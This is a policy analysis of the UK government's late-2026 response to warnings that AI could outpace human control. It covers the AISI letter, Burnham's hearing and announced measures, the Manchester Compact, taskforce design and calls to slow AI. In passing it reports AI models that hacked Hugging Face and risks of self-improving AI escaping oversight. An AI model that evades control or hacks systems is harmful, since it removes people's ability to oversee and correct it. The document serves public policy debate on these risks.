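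De Zoete and Burnikell concluded, while remaining "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. They reasoned, as quoted in news reports, that the leading companies already use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up development. Anthropic reported that its models led 26% of its research work in August, with a person watching. De Zoete and Burnikell argued that the prospect of self-improvement without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". According to the passages quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

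The letter also updated AISI's estimates of hacking ability. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that by November, AISI thought the strongest models released since its February estimate were improving even faster. Growth factors based on a 4.7-month doubling time are therefore probably too low for the most capable models.

The most important passage for ministers is de Zoete and Burnikell's warning, quoted by Self (2026) in *Burnham*, that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". If they are right, a government that waits for proof will act too late. This is an acute form of the Collingridge dilemma, because the period in which AI is easy to steer could end within months, possibly without anyone noticing until afterwards. The warning is plausible, since the companies hold the best evidence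 and, as METR found at Anthropic, do not always let outsiders publish it.

But the evidence for the warning is uneven. The 26% figure is Anthropic's measure of its own work, and leading research under supervision is much less than replacing the researchers. The faster growth in hacking ability is AISI's own finding, but it does not show that AI is about to improve itself. The DWP attack does not show this either, though Burnham discussed both at the same hearing. If the attackers used AI, it was a tool that already existed, and stopping them would not make future systems easier to control.

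As advice, the letter compares well with the SAGE minutes of early 2020. De Zoete and Burnikell stated their uncertainty in the same sentence as their conclusion, and Burnham had the letter published the day after it was dated. Having specialists close to the prime minister clearly helped, because no chain of generalists had to approve the wording first.

The letter was less useful than an ordinary submission for making a decision. In the passages that Burnham and reporters quoted, de Zoete and Burnikell describe the danger but do not recommend a response. A prime minister who accepted all of it would still have to decide whether to pass a law, seek a treaty, spend more on testing or do all three, and would need to know what AISI test result should trigger each.

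### The calls and the hearing

On Saturday 28 November, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sir Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He asked what they were seeing in their research, how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. He planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI in the following days.

These calls let the prime minister quickly reach people who know things that no official does. They also gave the companies a chance to shape his view during the weekend when he was deciding what to tell Parliament. A company head might exaggerate progress to impress investors, or play down a danger to avoid regulation. AISI's letter was the main protection against this, because it gave Burnham an assessment from people who test the models but do not sell them. However, AISI depends on the same companies for access, so the check was only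 partly independent.

The House of Commons Liaison Committee, which questions the prime minister on behalf of the other Commons committees, heard from Burnham on Monday 30 November. He read from AISI's letter and told MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He then announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair himself, and set out what Britain would seek when it takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on four principles:

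- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and malicious users cannot get hold of it.

### What Burnham decided and what he only announced

Burnham responded four days after DWP took its services offline and one day after the date on AISI's letter. That is very fast for Whitehall, but most of the measures he listed were at an early stage. The table sorts them using *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office statement that accompanied the hearing.

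| Measure | Position on 30 November | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation of the DWP attack | Ordered | Findings |
| Expert-led review at DWP | Burnham had asked DWP for it | The review and any changes |
| Review of every department's cyber defences | Burnham had asked the Cabinet Secretary to commission it | The review and any changes |
| AI Cabinet committee | Created, with Burnham as chair | Members, remit and meetings |
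| £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence | Already in the Budget | Dividing and spending it |
| Amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Promised | A vote in Parliament, then a review |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Due on 9 December | Publication and action |
| International AI standards from AISI | Promised before the next G20 meeting, in Miami | Publication and agreement |
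| Manchester Compact | An aim for 2027 | Agreement with other governments |

The measures that took effect immediately were instructions to people already working for the government, and needed no new law or money. Even these may have added little. Martin points out that it is unclear how the investigation differs from the normal procedure after an attack on a government body, and that a plan for protecting government systems had appeared only ten months earlier. Ministers had repeatedly delayed the National Cyber Action Plan, which covers the wider economy.

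The amendment is the clearest example of how far an announcement can be from a result. The bill would make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours and would increase fines for poor security. The government's amendment would add a promise to review whether the same rules should cover its own services. Parliament would have to pass the amendment, officials carry out the review, and ministers accept its conclusions before a department like DWP faced any new duty. The caution is defensible, because fining a department mainly moves public money from one account to another. But it means private hospitals' suppliers could face stricter legal duties than DWP, which pays the state pension.

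The £500 million is in addition to £200 million from the last Spending Review. It has to cover AI testing, AI-powered defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, and the statement does not say how it will be divided. AISI's planned budget was £60 million a year, so a modest share of the new money could double its spending on tests, but the same amount spread across thousands of schools would buy each of them very little.

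The AI Cabinet committee could prove the most important of these decisions because, unlike the Taskforce, it can by convention bind the whole government. Its ministers could settle in an afternoon what would otherwise need weeks of letters, and because the prime minister chairs it, departments cannot ignore the outcome. Burnham has thus avoided, at least formally, Johnson's mistake of leaving COBR to another minister in early 2020. His statement did not name the committee's members or explain how technical advice would reach them, and his other commitments may limit how often it meets.

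The statement does not mention the AI Taskforce or Vallance either. Burnham gave the urgent work to AISI, the Cabinet Secretary and DWP. Vallance may well have advised him privately, and the Taskforce, created to spread the use of AI in public services, was not the obvious choice to investigate an attack on one. Still, in the first crisis after the reorganisation, the publicly visible advice came through AISI. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking tasks that AI can manage would have almost doubled in the 129 days between the Taskforce's launch and the hearing.

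### Scepticism about taskforces

Officials had grown tired of taskforces before Burnham created this one. Keenan calls the problem "taskforce fatigue" and gives two main causes. A new central unit often duplicates the work of people already coordinating departments from the centre. It can also sideline officials elsewhere who know the subject, by using their work only as raw material or by starting again without them. She was writing about three other taskforces that Haigh chairs, on the cost of living, public control and community renewal, but both problems could easily affect the AI Taskforce. By the end of November, it shared the OPMC with those three taskforces, AISI and the officials who normally follow each department's work.

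Keenan argues that taskforces succeed when they deal with a subject no single department owns, sit at the centre of government under a powerful minister, and start while the policy is still taking shape. The AI Taskforce meets most of these conditions, although Narayan has less authority in government than Haigh. Keenan advises taskforces to keep the core team small, borrow people who already work on the subject for part of their time, and appoint someone to find out how people outside the unit see it. She acknowledges that this means giving up some control and tolerating blurred responsibilities.

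Unclear responsibilities are easier to accept in a long-term plan than in an emergency. If nobody is sure whether Narayan, Vallance, Ilott or de Zoete should warn departments about a dangerous model, each may assume another has done it. The government could keep Keenan's loose arrangement for everyday work and still write down who decides what in a crisis.

The Institute for Government made a more basic criticism of the previous government's plans. It warned Darren Jones, then the minister responsible for state reform, that relying on taskforces could bring temporary results on a few subjects but would leave the system unchanged. Burnham's supporters could answer that he has also rebuilt the centre of government, which is a larger change than adding a unit. But the reorganisation does not by itself give DWP more people who can secure its systems or judge a supplier's claims.

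### Whether the Taskforce needs powers and its own budget

Keenan notes that calling a body a "taskforce" does not automatically give it formal powers. The AI Taskforce lacks a ring-fenced budget and the right to direct departments, and could be given both. The argument is that without them it is responsible for results it cannot produce. Bingham insisted on a dedicated budget before she took her job, and it let her team negotiate with companies without asking several departments for contributions.

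The budget is the easier of the two to justify. With its own money, the Taskforce could pay for trials in departments that would not risk their own funds, and could stop paying if a trial failed. The Treasury would worry that a protected fund encourages spending for its own sake, particularly when the goal is as broad as "growth". Releasing the money in stages would address much of that concern. However, money would solve less of the problem for Vallance than it did for Bingham, because her team bought the vaccines itself, whereas AI changes a public service only if the people who run it reorganise their work around the technology.

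A general power to direct departments would therefore address the real obstacle, but it would create an accountability problem. If the Taskforce ordered DWP to install a system that wrongly stopped people's benefits, McFadden would have to answer to Parliament for a decision he had opposed. The Taskforce would also know less than DWP's staff about how benefits work. Universal credit went badly at first because its designers left out the people who understood operations, and a central unit giving orders could repeat that mistake on a larger scale.

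The argument is much stronger for security, because one department's weak system can give an attacker a way into others, the right action is often obvious, and a few days' delay can be damaging. A narrow power to make a department fix a known flaw or disconnect a system would be worth having, provided the department's minister could appeal quickly to the Cabinet committee. That power would probably belong with the government's cyber specialists rather than the Taskforce.

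### Promoting AI and warning about it

In July, the government presented AI mainly as an opportunity. Burnham spoke of "a new industrial revolution", and the Taskforce's remit covered public services, growth and prosperity. By 30 November he was warning that AI might escape human control, although he told MPs that it was not "all doom". The same minister, office and now Cabinet committee are responsible for both the opportunities and the risks.

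Coleman and Lawrence argued in an essay for the Centre for British Progress that the Taskforce should have one mission. A unit with a single aim is easier to judge, and its staff do not have to argue for conflicting aims. Officials who have promised that AI will save a department billions of pounds have a reason to doubt or delay a test result that would stop the department from using it. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as being in a delicate position while calls for regulation grow.

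The reply is that somebody has to weigh the benefits against the dangers, and the prime minister is the right person. Separate departments for promotion and safety would take the same dispute to him, probably later and with less shared evidence. Some people also want both promotion and safety. Fortune (2026) quotes one advocate of guardrails who welcomed the AI minister's place at Cabinet and hoped for both serious investment in British AI and official recognition that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) is a security threat. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment in July, thought Burnham's difficulty would be balancing his priorities at home against increasingly tense international politics.

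AISI's letter is the best evidence so far that the combined arrangement can work when the news is bad. Two of AISI's leaders sent the prime minister a blunt warning about an industry he hoped would drive growth, and he asked them to publish it. But he wanted to use that warning, and one that embarrassed him would be a harder test. If AISI found that an AI system his Taskforce had promoted was unsafe, for example, he would decide whether to publish the finding and would also have the most to lose from it. AISI could have a standing right to send its warnings to a parliamentary committee at the same time as to ministers, with a confidential version where secrecy was necessary.

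AISI also has no legal powers, and its location does not change that. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls AISI "highly effective" but warns that its way of working is under threat because it relies on companies' goodwill for early access. In September, the chair of the Commons science committee asked the government, in a letter published by UK Parliament, whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. In his statement of 30 November, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but he did not propose to compel them.

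Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the case for binding rules has become much stronger since Labour promised them in 2024. That promise rested largely on what AI might one day do. Since then, a model has found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, and the chancellor has warned banks to prepare for a major incident. The government can reply that a G20 agreement would reach American companies more reliably than a British law. But Britain could pursue both, and it would be more persuasive in asking other countries to accept independent checks if it already required them at home.

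### Slowing the technology instead

The remedies so far would all help the government keep up with AI. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers called for slowing AI down instead. Others wanted to ban only the most dangerous kind. In July, PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* argued that Britain should prepare for the possibility that even the developers cannot reliably control their most advanced systems.

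Slowing AI progress appeals to people who have given up on Whitehall reform because it can offset decision lag as much as faster decisions would. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of 5.9 during a twelve-month lag. Halving the lag cuts that factor to 2.4, and so does halving the speed of progress, which makes the doubling time 9.4 months. Slower progress would also help every department, regulator and company at once, without anyone having to rewrite a business case. Halving both the lag and the speed of progress would reduce the factor to about 1.6.

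Warnings from inside the industry gave the idea more force that month. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would threaten humanity's survival within ten years at more than 10%. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that he considered the risk from current models low and was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making such a system safe. His probability is a personal judgement that nobody can check. It is less useful than his point about the missing plan, which is similar to what AISI concluded in its letter two months later.

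Darren Jones, who had left the government by then, wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD to call for a treaty on superintelligence. He stressed that he had never wanted to ban innovation. The treaty would restrict only the development of systems far beyond today's, so hospitals could still use AI to read scans.

Britain cannot do much of this alone, because most leading developers are American and a British ban would move the work elsewhere. A treaty would need a definition of superintelligence that inspectors could apply before anyone had built it, and a way to detect secret development. Countries that stayed out could catch up with those that joined. A slowdown would also delay benefits, including AI that helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. These are serious objections to an immediate ban, but several apply equally to the Manchester Compact, which also needs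 other governments to agree and a way to check that developers comply.

The government has moved some way towards the critics. Under Starmer, ministers told the Lords that existing regulators would deal with AI, drawing on AISI's findings. Westminster Brief recorded one exchange in which a peer reminded the minister that the head of MI5 had warned of autonomous systems that might evade human control. Burnham now gives the same warning. But none of his four principles limits the pace of development, and he has not endorsed a pause or a ban.

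His first principle could still lead to one. It requires that people always be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene. If AISI is right that no reliable evidence shows current techniques will work on much more capable systems, a strict reading of the principle would stop companies from building such systems until that evidence exists. Burnham has not explained who would apply the test or what would happen to a company that failed it. Amodei has outlined his own plan for a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, according to a headline in The Straits Times, so at least one leading developer might accept some limit.

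The G20 leaders are not due to meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, and Burnham accepted on 30 November that the world could not wait that long. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete would grow almost sixfold in the year between the hearing and the summit.
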